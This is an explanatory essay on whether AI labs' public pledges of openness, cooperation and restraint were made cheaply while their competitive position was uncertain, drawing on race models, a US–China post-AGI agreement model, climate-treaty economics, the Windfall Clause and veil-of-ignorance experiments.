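# AI lab pledges made before the lab knew whether it would lead or trail

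## What the labs pledged, and what it means to lead or trail

Companies that build large AI models have often publicly promised to share what they learn, help a rival or hold back a dangerous system. Some made these promises before anyone could tell who would end up ahead. OpenAI (2015), the organisation that later made ChatGPT, introduced itself as a non-profit whose researchers would publish their work and share any patents with the world. It now sells access to its best models and keeps their weights and training methods private. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reversed course faster. In July 2024, its chief executive published an open letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", according to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model, in what Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence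 Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. Both companies may have changed their minds about openness, or they may have held the same views throughout and acted differently because their position in the race changed.

### Promises to share, to cooperate and to hold back

An openness pledge is a public promise to share research, code or models. OpenAI's 2015 announcement is the usual example, though its wording was softer than people tend to remember. OpenAI said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish".

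A cooperation pledge is a promise to work with competitors or to stand aside for them. OpenAI made one in the stop-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter. If a safety-minded project that shared its values came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

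A restraint pledge is a promise to slow, pause or forgo some development or release. Anthropic made one in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures had not kept up.

Promises to publish and to be careful can conflict, because a lab will sooner or later build something that would be careless to publish. On a mission page from its first years, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds. In its Charter, it likewise commits to publishing most of its research "today" and predicts that safety and security concerns will reduce this later. So a lab that stops publishing may have predicted that it would, and whether it broke its promise depends on why it stopped.

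Some pledges are position-conditional, meaning that their text makes them depend on what rivals do or on whether the lab is ahead. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, for example, applies only while someone else is closer to AGI, so OpenAI cannot violate it while in the lead. A lab can behave differently when it leads and still keep such a pledge. The 2015 openness pledge had no such condition, so OpenAI's later conduct calls for an explanation.

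### What a lab can open

A lab can release some parts of a model and keep others private. It can publish a paper and little else, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020, when outsiders could use the model only through the company's own interface. It can publish code, as OpenAI did in 2016 with Gym, a toolkit for training software agents by trial and error. It can publish weights, as Meta did with its Llama series. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with enough hardware can load and run them. Or it can publish training data, as the volunteer collective EleutherAI did with the Pile, a large text collection. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, even if everything else stays private. A closed model is available only through the developer's product or paid interface.

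*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The language model Gopher was fully closed, and nobody outside the Google laboratory DeepMind could examine it. The next level is staged release, and its main example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. Then come hosted access through a website or chat service, access through a programming interface, downloadable models, and fully open systems such as BLOOM, which a community of over a thousand researchers built in public. In Solaiman's timeline, the more powerful language models moved toward the closed end after GPT-2, especially those of large companies, and the models at the open end came mostly from small organisations founded to be open.

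Licences complicate this scale. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness, which is how many of 17 components (data, training code, documentation and so on) a developer releases, from openness, which is whether the licences let people use those components freely. BLOOM sits at Solaiman's fully open end but fails the openness test because its licence restricts what users may do. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for weights, code and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Much of what companies market as open source, including Llama, is open weights by that standard.

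*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents of 41 releases against 24 points about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points. None of them gave access to training code, and only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired its data. The other 14 releases, which came with code and data resources, averaged 16.07, though part of that gap follows from how the two groups were defined. The trend within model families matters more here, because scores dropped even while the weights stayed open. Meta's Llama scored 10, then 6, then 8, and the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3. A low score means only that the documents fell short of a criterion. Still, a lab can evidently keep a promise to release weights while disclosing less about much of the rest,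 and a study that records only whether the weights were released will miss this.

Whether a developer counts as open also depends on which of its models is considered. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) classifies developers by their flagship and puts eight in the closed group, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Mistral, a French company that became known for its open-weight models. Several developers release lesser models on different terms. OpenAI, for example, released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 but kept its flagships proprietary (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). The flagship is the better test of whether openness follows rank, because it is the model a leader has most to lose by sharing.

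### Ahead on which measure?

A lab's competitive position is how far ahead of or behind its rivals it is on a given date, by a stated measure. The choice of measure matters a good deal.

An obvious way to judge whether a lab leads or trails is by the capability of its models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. It infers how difficult each benchmark is from models tested on several of them, so that success on hard tests counts for more, and it requires at least four results per model. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight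 models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make open labs look closer to the front than they are.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led this index with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that Anthropic's model led 167 to 164 on software-engineering benchmarks alone. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to less than two months of progress. Ranks this close are unstable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm with its own index, had Fable 5.1 first and Astra second on 4 September, and the two level five days later. In late November the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the two labs' best public models in a tie on Epoch's index at about 174. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon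 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Revenue gives a clearer order, though the two companies calculate their figures differently. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a regulatory filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion in September. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that investors had arrived at $70 billion by applying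 Anthropic's method to OpenAI. Anthropic had started well behind, and *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes it overtaking its rival.

Ranking the labs by users gives yet another order. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in April 2026. The analyst Brent Thill, cited in a Chinese-language report by 余, *AI產業版圖洗牌？*, thought that Anthropic had very probably passed OpenAI in revenue, but he still counted OpenAI as a key leader because of its users and capital.

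This makes it easy to cherry-pick, even unintentionally, because anyone who believes that labs close when they lead can usually find some measure on which a closing lab was leading. A fair test fixes the measure and the date before checking which lab led. Even then, it may miss why managers made their decision, because they act on their own estimate of their lab's rank and know about unreleased models that no outside index covers.

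### Choosing a rule before knowing one's role

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that self-interested people can agree on political rules because they choose them before they know which side of later disputes they will be on. Someone who might end up in the majority or the minority has a selfish reason to want a rule that treats both tolerably. Later writers call this situation a veil of uncertainty.

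Suppose two evenly matched labs consider a rule that whichever one leads must publish its weights. Under this rule, the leader loses 4 units of value and the follower gains 6. Each lab has an even chance of either role, so each expects to gain 1 (half of 6 minus half of 4), and both sign. Once one of them leads, it faces a certain loss of 4 and would like to leave the agreement, even though its goals haven't changed.

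John Rawls's veil of ignorance, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), resembles Buchanan and Tullock's uncertainty but serves a different purpose. Rawls asks readers to imagine people who choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or even their conception of a good life. He stipulates this ignorance to make the choice impartial, whereas Buchanan and Tullock describe uncertainty that people actually face and that eventually ends. A lab that promised openness because it thought openness fair still has that reason after it takes the lead, but a lab that promised because it might have been the follower has lost its reason and needs a contract, a law or its reputation to hold it to its word.

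Real pledges fit the veil argument imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock had in mind a rule that binds everyone, but OpenAI's 2015 promise bound no rival, so OpenAI could not expect Google's research in return. The argument therefore does more to explain why the promise required so little of OpenAI at the time than why a lab would make it.

Some labs also knew more than others about their position when they made their pledges. OpenAI's founders wrote that the outcome of their venture was uncertain. They knew they were newcomers facing Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, but could not know where they would finish. The Star reported that doubters said Meta had embraced open source because it came late and wanted to open up the field. If they were right, Meta already knew it was behind when Zuckerberg wrote his 2024 letter.

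### Changed preferences or a changed position

Suppose, then, that a lab has abandoned a promise. Its preferences may have changed. The economist Robert Strotz described in the 1950s how a person can make a plan, learn nothing new, and reject the plan when the time comes to carry it out, as when someone resolves in January to save money from March and in March prefers to spend it. This is time inconsistency. For a lab it would mean that openness once ranked above profit and later ranked below it, with the lab's standing among its rivals the same. (Economists also use the term, after Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's work of 1977, for plans that were best to announce and are no longer best to carry out, even though nobody's goals have shifted.)

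Alternatively, the lab's preferences stayed the same and its position changed. A lab that always wanted to be open as long as it gave up little by doing so will be open when it trails and closed when it leads. On the day the lab closes, outsiders can't distinguish this from a change in preferences. They can if the lab later falls behind, because a lab with constant preferences should open up again, while one whose preferences shifted has no reason to. Or the lab's beliefs may have changed, for instance because it learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought.

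### Rival explanations and what they predict

One hypothesis among several is that a lab's openness depends on whether it leads or trails. Solaiman's finding about organisations founded to be open supports another, that some developers share because they think it right. Others point to safety. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts critics' warnings that users can strip out the safeguards of an open-weight model and that the developer cannot repair a flaw centrally once copies are circulating.

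Money is a fourth explanation. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money its models required, and Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to over $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Investors who put in that much want something to sell. But a business model can favour openness too. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers for running them on its cloud. The cloud service is a complement to the model, so its value rises when the model becomes cheaper or better.

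| Explanation | If the lab pulls ahead | If the lab falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Closes its flagship | Opens its flagship again |
| Principle | Stays open, at a cost | Stays open |
| Safety | Withholds models it judges dangerous, and can still share weaker ones | Same rule; may open a model if equally capable ones are already public |
| Capital and business model | Closes if it sells access to the model; stays open if it sells a complement | Follows its source of income, and changes course when that changes |

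Competitive position, safety concerns and the need for capital would all give a company like OpenAI reason to become less open as it takes the lead. The leader's newest model is the most capable in the world, so it is also likely to be the riskiest to release and among the most expensive to build. Becoming less open at that point is therefore weak evidence for any one of these motives.

The effect of a lab's position can also be more complicated than the first row suggests. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a developer that expects to lose its customer to a newcomer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can, whereas one that wants to keep the customer restricts openness. Closing would then be a sign that a lab is defending its position, whether or not it leads.

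Labs that fall behind, or that stop releasing open models while they trail, are more informative. Meta seems to be an example of the second. Muse Spark came out of an expensive overhaul meant to let the company keep pace with its rivals, and even in September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among the labs. Under the plain version of the position hypothesis, a company in that position should have stayed open. The reversal may be only partial, though. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported on launch day that Zuckerberg had promised new open source models in the Muse family.

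## Formal models: why a pledge is cheap before positions are known

Expected loss offers a simple explanation of why, under the position hypothesis, a lab would promise something that it will later want to take back. Suppose that a lab loses an amount C by keeping a pledge if it leads and nothing if it trails, because a trailing lab has few secrets worth protecting. A lab that puts its chance of leading at p then expects to lose p times C by keeping the pledge.

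Suppose a lab puts its chance of leading at 5% and is considering a pledge to publish its research. If it does lead, keeping the pledge will cost it $10 billion in sales to rivals who copy its work. In the meantime, the pledge is worth $1 billion, because some good researchers will work for less at a lab that publishes, and donors and officials prefer such a lab. The expected cost is 5% of $10 billion, or $0.5 billion. Pledging therefore leaves the lab $0.5 billion ahead in expectation, so it has reason to pledge even if it cares only about money.

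Suppose the lab then takes the lead. Its preferences haven't changed, but the 5% chance has become a certainty. Keeping the pledge now costs $10 billion and brings a benefit of $1 billion, assuming the benefit lasts only as long as the pledge does. The lab will break the pledge unless doing so costs it more than $9 billion on top of the lost benefit, for example through a lawsuit or a hostile regulator. If it has already received the benefit and can keep it, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion.

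The pledge is cheap here mainly because the lab is unlikely to lead, rather than because its position is uncertain. A lab certain to trail could make the same promise for free. A lab with an even chance of leading would expect the pledge to cost $5 billion for a benefit of $1 billion, so it would not make the promise unless it valued openness for its own sake. With these numbers, the expected cost exceeds the benefit once p, the probability of leading, passes 10%, so a lab whose chances are improving may regret its promise well before it leads.

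The people the lab hopes to impress care mostly about what the leader does. The lab keeps its word in the 95% of cases where it trails, when few people need its models, and breaks it in the 5% where it leads. A recruit who worked this through wouldn't accept much of a pay cut, so the pledge earns its $1 billion only if the audience is trusting or the lab can make the pledge binding. The lab in this example would do so if it had to, since a binding pledge is still worth $0.5 billion to it. But if a non-binding pledge brings in the same $1 billion, the lab will prefer that, because it can drop the pledge before it has to bear the cost of keeping it. A lab's refusal to make a pledge binding is therefore some evidence about its intentions, but not strong evidence, because an honest lab may also want discretion, since an irrevocable promise to publish would cover dangerous models too.

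### A deal between two powers that might each win

An agreement between two parties differs from a pledge by a lab acting alone. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, models such an agreement in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the model, the United States and China are approaching a period of extremely rapid AI progress. Whichever power gets decisively ahead will control 10,000 units of resources, and the other will be left with 1 unit. Before they know who will win, they can agree to share the 10,000.

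Both sides have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. One unit gives a utility of 0, 100 units give 2, and 10,000 give 4. A gamble with even odds of ending up with 1 unit or 10,000 therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split guarantees each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the United States has a probability p of winning, its gamble has a utility of 4p. The even split has a utility of log 5,000, or about 3.70, so the United States accepts it as long as p is below about 0.92. By symmetry, China accepts as long as p is above about 0.08. Outside that range, the favourite prefers the gamble to an even split. Some deal would still suit both sides, but its terms would have to be more lopsided the likelier the favourite is to win. The table gives the guaranteed amount that each side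 would consider as good as its gamble. The gain from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 after both sides have received that amount.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Gamble's worth to the favourite | Gamble's worth to the other side | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting for news shrinks the gain from a deal on average, even if one side is already well ahead. If one power has a 90% chance of winning today, and next year's news will move that to either 81% or 99% with equal probability, the gain is 6,016 now and will average about 4,570 next year. The general proof combines the fact that sensible forecasters can't expect their own estimate to drift in a particular direction with the fact that the gain falls faster and faster as the odds move away from even. A shift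 towards certainty therefore reduces the gain by more than an equal shift towards even odds would increase it. The weaker side has more reason to settle early, while the favourite has some reason to hold out unless the weaker side offers it better terms for signing now. If the same holds among labs, those that are behind should tend to be the ones proposing to share.

All of this gain comes from risk aversion. A party that cared only about its average result would value the even-odds gamble at 5,000.5 units and would turn down a guaranteed 5,000. The size of the stakes matters too. In Forethought's second example, two parties will each end up with either 100 or 25 units and are less averse to risk (square-root utility). Pooling their resources is then worth only about 11% more to each than the gamble. Companies are probably closer to this example than great powers are, because a company that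 loses a technology race can usually stay in business, and its shareholders can also own its rivals.

OpenAI's 2015 promise was one-sided, so it was not a deal of this kind. If one power in Forethought's model pledged on its own to give away half its winnings, it would have 5,000 units after a victory instead of 10,000, and still 1 after a defeat. That is worse than making no pledge, whatever the odds. With only a 5% chance of winning, though, the pledge lowers the value of its prospects very little, from the equivalent of about 1.58 guaranteed units to 1.53. Because there is always some loss, a one-sided pledge always needs another reward, such as the recruits and goodwill in the invented example. Economic models of open release add commercial rewards.

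A mutual deal has to hold even after one party discovers that it could win outright. Great powers have no court above them, and Forethought points out that reputational damage and sanctions will hardly deter a country that gains a decisive advantage by cheating. It suggests that the two sides could grow in step and inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties, so that neither could win with a single act of cheating. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against the side that built them. A third option is to sign for a limited period, but whoever was stronger at renewal would then demand better terms, which would defeat much of the purpose of agreeing early. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that such a deal could work, but admits that these mechanisms may be too untested for leaders to trust.

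Labs are better placed than countries to make binding pledges, because courts can enforce their contracts. But an announcement on a website is seldom a contract.

Forethought also discusses why breaking an early agreement might be justified. People who commit before they understand the stakes can make real mistakes, and its author wants ways to void such deals. But it is hard to distinguish someone who reasoned badly at the time from someone who reasoned well and then lost the bet. The same problem arises when a lab says that it was wrong to promise openness. The lab made a mistake if it overlooked a danger that it could have foreseen, but it merely regrets the consequences if it always knew that openness would disadvantage a leader and then became the leader.

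### A race in which ignorance keeps everyone careful

A lab that slows down to keep a restraint pledge may lose to one that doesn't slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

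A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 2, and neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, or ε/2. Its expected payoff is s higher if it wins than if it loses, so the better chance of winning raises its expected payoff by s × ε/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain never exceeds this loss, because s can't be greater than 1, so both teams choose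 complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. With n teams and an enmity of e, the safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team has little to lose by cutting safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 1 runs a 50% risk of disaster if it wins. The stronger team always wins, and if both capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

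When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader sets its safety level equal to its gap over the second team, or to 1 if the gap is larger than that. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is 0.3, the follower would have to take no precautions at all to overtake, so it has nothing to gain. (With less enmity, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by e, the level of enmity.) Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

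So the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Their model contains no promises, but the result bears on them. Two teams that know nothing could each promise complete safety without giving anything up, because each would choose it anyway. Once they know all the capabilities, the leader will still want to keep that promise only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in one case out of four. For restraint pledges, the margin between labs may therefore matter more than which of them is in front, and OpenAI and Anthropic have lately been close together.

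The pattern doesn't hold equally well for all values. The formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Set-up | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With less enmity and a smaller role for skill, the race is safer when every team knows everything than when each team knows only about itself. With five teams, complete ignorance barely improves safety. Each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning as things stand, so it risks little by cutting corners. Since more than two labs are competing to build frontier models, the last row is probably closer to reality than the first, and in that row ignorance does far less to keep teams careful.

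### How learning the positions can calm a race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to the model. States race for a military technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon, and a parameter m sets how strongly performance determines the winner. When m is 0, both sides have an even chance whatever they do. A state that is ahead by 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time if m is 1, 95% of the time if m is 6, and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

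Learning the positions now has two opposite effects. States that discover they are close together cut corners to gain an edge, as before. States that discover they are far apart cut fewer corners, because the laggard sees that corner-cutting won't close the gap and the leader sees it has room to be careful. When luck plays a large part in the race, the second effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private information. Private information is safer only when the race is highly decisive. With an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, the switch happens at an m of about 6.

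Total ignorance is still at least as safe as private information for every value of m. But Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a "lower bound" on what states know, since real participants usually have some idea of how to build what they are racing for. If so, the realistic choice is between private and public knowledge, and the argument for staying ignorant is much weaker.

The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public knowledge of the Soviet stock might have prevented this buildup. But in 1957 Americans learned from Sputnik that a close rival was slightly ahead, and the United States revived its delayed satellite project and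 launched a satellite within four months. These cases were easy to choose with hindsight, so they show how the model would apply but don't test it.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of nuclear physics, American, German and Soviet scientists published important fission results in ordinary journals when nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible. American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, as success came to look more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a rise in decisiveness, because extra effort had begun to produce progress more reliably. The Americans became secretive even though who was ahead had not changed. If AI research has also become more predictable since 2015, labs could have grown more guarded for the same reason, and a study that looked only at their rank would attribute the change to the wrong cause.

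In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the role of luck to explain why leading AI labs published their capability results and still invested in safety, which the earlier model would not have predicted. They also warn against relying heavily on any single model, including their own. Experiments, such as a race game run in 2026, can test how people behave in such races.

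### Climate treaties and the timing of agreement

Climate negotiators can likewise sign a treaty before or after scientists work out which countries will benefit most from it. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) concluded that agreement is easier beforehand, when countries still expect similar benefits, and that better scientific information might even make the world worse off.

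The model has three countries. Each bears the cost of its own cuts in emissions and benefits from everyone's, and countries that join the treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group. Suppose each unit of total cuts will turn out to be worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and a country's cost is half the square of its own cut. Before anyone knows which country is which, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. If all three join, each cuts by 6 and expects a payoff of 18. If one stays out, the other two cut by 4 each, and the outsider cuts by 2 and also expects a payoff of 18. By assumption, an indifferent country joins, so the treaty barely holds.

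The treaty fails once the countries learn their benefits. The country with a benefit of 1 stays out because it would get 0 from joining the other two and 10.5 from staying out. The country with a benefit of 2 then leaves too, because it would get 9.5 from a treaty with the remaining country and 10 without one. Total cuts fall from 18 to 6, and the combined payoff falls from 54 to 29.

Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, confirmed this for larger numbers of countries, with a treaty of three members before learning and two afterwards. They also showed that the result depends on the assumptions. If all the countries will benefit equally but don't know by how much, learning leaves them better off on average. Payments between members also change the result. In the example, the country with a benefit of 3 gets 36 from the full treaty and would get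 22.5 outside it, so it can pay the reluctant country 10.5 to stay in and still be better off. With nine or more countries, such payments support larger treaties after learning than before, because the members then know where cooperation is worth most.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also allowed payments and found that the timing made no significant difference. The outcome depended on how the others react when a country quits. With four or more countries, even a treaty that everyone signs early fails if the rest keep cooperating after one leaves, but it can hold if everyone stops cooperating as soon as anyone leaves. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, found that when risk-averse countries contribute to a shared good, uncertainty tends to reduce each member's effort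 but may bring in more members. The pattern reverses when countries try to reduce a shared harm.

In Na and Shin's model, signing early substitutes for paying the country that turns out to gain least. For an openness pledge, that country corresponds to the leading lab, which gives away the most and learns the least from others. If trailing labs could pay the leader to keep publishing, it would matter less whether the labs had agreed before or after they knew their positions. But an openness pledge rules out such payments almost by definition, since the lab promises to share its work for free.

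### The Windfall Clause

According to the EA Forum's *Windfall clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed a pledge designed around low expected cost. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that adopts the clause binds itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The suggested threshold is an annual profit of at least 1% of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue run rate is less than a tenth of that, so even a leading lab is a long way from owing anything substantial.

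The clause is legally defensible because it is unlikely to be triggered. American company directors must act in the interests of the corporation, and a promise to give away a fortune might seem to violate that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause is "low-cost in expectation", since its main obligations begin only after an unlikely event, while better relations with employees, consumers, citizens and governments begin at once. The invented lab made the same comparison between p times C and the benefit of pledging. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose small payments at profits somewhat below the threshold, partly for legal reasons. OpenAI helped fund their work.

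Unlike a promise to publish, the clause is meant to be a contract, and the outside body that would receive the money could presumably sue for it. In principle, that solves the problem of the loose promise. It is less clear whether a court could collect from a company that earned more than 1% of world output, because such a company would be richer than many governments.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) goes against the simple veil argument. It combines the clause with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and finds that firms often become more willing to sign a strong version as they learn their relative positions. This may be because, under public information, the leader's safety level equals its margin divided by the follower's enmity, so a leader can be more careful if it makes its victory less painful for the follower. With two teams and a µ of 2, reducing the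 enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%. A leader therefore has a selfish reason to promise to share its winnings, and that reason becomes clearer once it knows that it leads.

This result applies to sharing money after the race ends. Publishing weights during the race would presumably work differently, because it helps the follower catch up and so shrinks the lead that the leader's safety depends on. Still, the result shows that taking the lead doesn't necessarily make every kind of promise less attractive.

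### Did the founders lack any idea of their rank?

These models differ in how much ignorance they require. Armstrong and colleagues require teams to be ignorant of even their own capability. They argue in a footnote that AI organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is or which route leads to it, and so are "effectively ignorant" of their ability to build it. That was a reasonable description of 2013, but it is less convincing as a claim about rank, since a small laboratory can know that it has less money and computing hardware than Google without knowing how hard AI will be. Forethought says only that the parties to its deals face a partial veil of ignorance.

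The expected-cost argument doesn't require a lab to be ignorant of its position, and it is strongest for a lab that expects to trail. OpenAI's founders professed uncertainty in 2015, which is compatible with either a 5% or a 50% chance of leading. If they privately thought 5%, the pledge had a low expected cost and is weak evidence that they valued openness. Google, as the favourite, would also have had no interest in a mutual deal on even terms. If the founders thought 50% and understood what openness would cost a leader, the pledge had a high expected cost, and they must have placed a very high value on openness itself or the support it brought them. They may also not have considered that cost, because nobody was earning billions of dollars from AI models in 2015. In that case they were wrong about C in the example, and their later conduct would reflect a change in what they knew.

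If Meta already knew it was behind, as its doubters thought, its pledge required little sacrifice even without uncertainty about its position. A trailing lab also has more to gain from pledging, because it needs to attract researchers who could work for the leader, and it can offer them openness, which the leader may not. This benefit is largest when the lab is weak and shrinks as its reputation grows, just as the sacrifice it expects to make by keeping the pledge increases. Such a lab would start to back away from its promise while it was still catching up, so the date it took the lead may be the wrong time to look for the change.

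## Experiments on choosing before and after people know their position

In theory, a lab that promised openness when it expected to trail has a selfish reason to withdraw the promise once it leads. Psychologists can test whether people in a similar situation do this by having them choose a rule before they know whom it will favour, telling them their position, and then asking them to choose again.

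### Choosing again once the position is known

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 people in total, all living in Britain. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, not knowing that the other three members were bots, and expected a bonus of up to £1.50 that grew with their own harvest. The members' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and the participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. Under the worst-off principle, the assistant helped the members with the sparsest fields. Under the maximising principle, it helped those with the densest fields in order to collect as many trees as possible. Some participants chose before they knew their own field and others chose afterwards.

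Participants who didn't know their field picked the principle favoring the worst-off more often. In the second study, which had 776 usable participants, their odds of picking it were 2.6 times those of participants who knew.

After the harvest, the software gave everyone a new field at random and asked them to choose a principle for another round. The informative cases are people whose first choice had benefited them and would now hurt them. For example, someone who chose the worst-off principle and received help in a sparse field might now have a dense one. This is the experiment's closest parallel to a lab that promised to share while it trailed and then took the lead. In the second study, 66% of the people in this situation who had first chosen in ignorance kept the principle, against 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the maximising principle and now had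 a sparse field, only 29% and 33% respectively kept it. Choosing in ignorance therefore made people more likely to keep their principle only if it favoured the worst-off.

The gap between 66% and 30% probably exaggerates how much ignorance strengthens a person's commitment. Many of the people who knew their field had presumably picked the principle that paid them, and when their field changed they again picked the one that paid, so their preferences had stayed the same. The group sizes fit this reading. In the second study, 166 people who had known their field faced the temptation to switch, compared with 96 who had not known, because people who did not know their field could match a principle to it only by luck.

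The 66% is more useful than the gap for understanding pledges. A third of the people who chose to help the worst-off before knowing their own position dropped that principle when it no longer benefited them. The second choice was hypothetical, so keeping the principle cost them nothing, and more of them might have switched if real money had been at stake. The figure also comes from fewer than 96 people.

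The first and third studies also found that people who had chosen in ignorance were more likely to keep their choice. In the third, participants harvested a virtual orchard, and the team left 421 of the 707 usable participants out of this test because their harvests didn't match the rank of their fields. Two smaller studies found no significant difference. In one, participants knew that the other players were bots. In the other, the principles were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and ignorance didn't significantly change even the first choice. Weidinger and colleagues think that choices last when people have reasoned about fairness, and that these two set-ups weakened such reasoning. But these two studies could easily have missed a real difference, because each had only about 200 usable participants, few of whom would have faced a temptation to switch.

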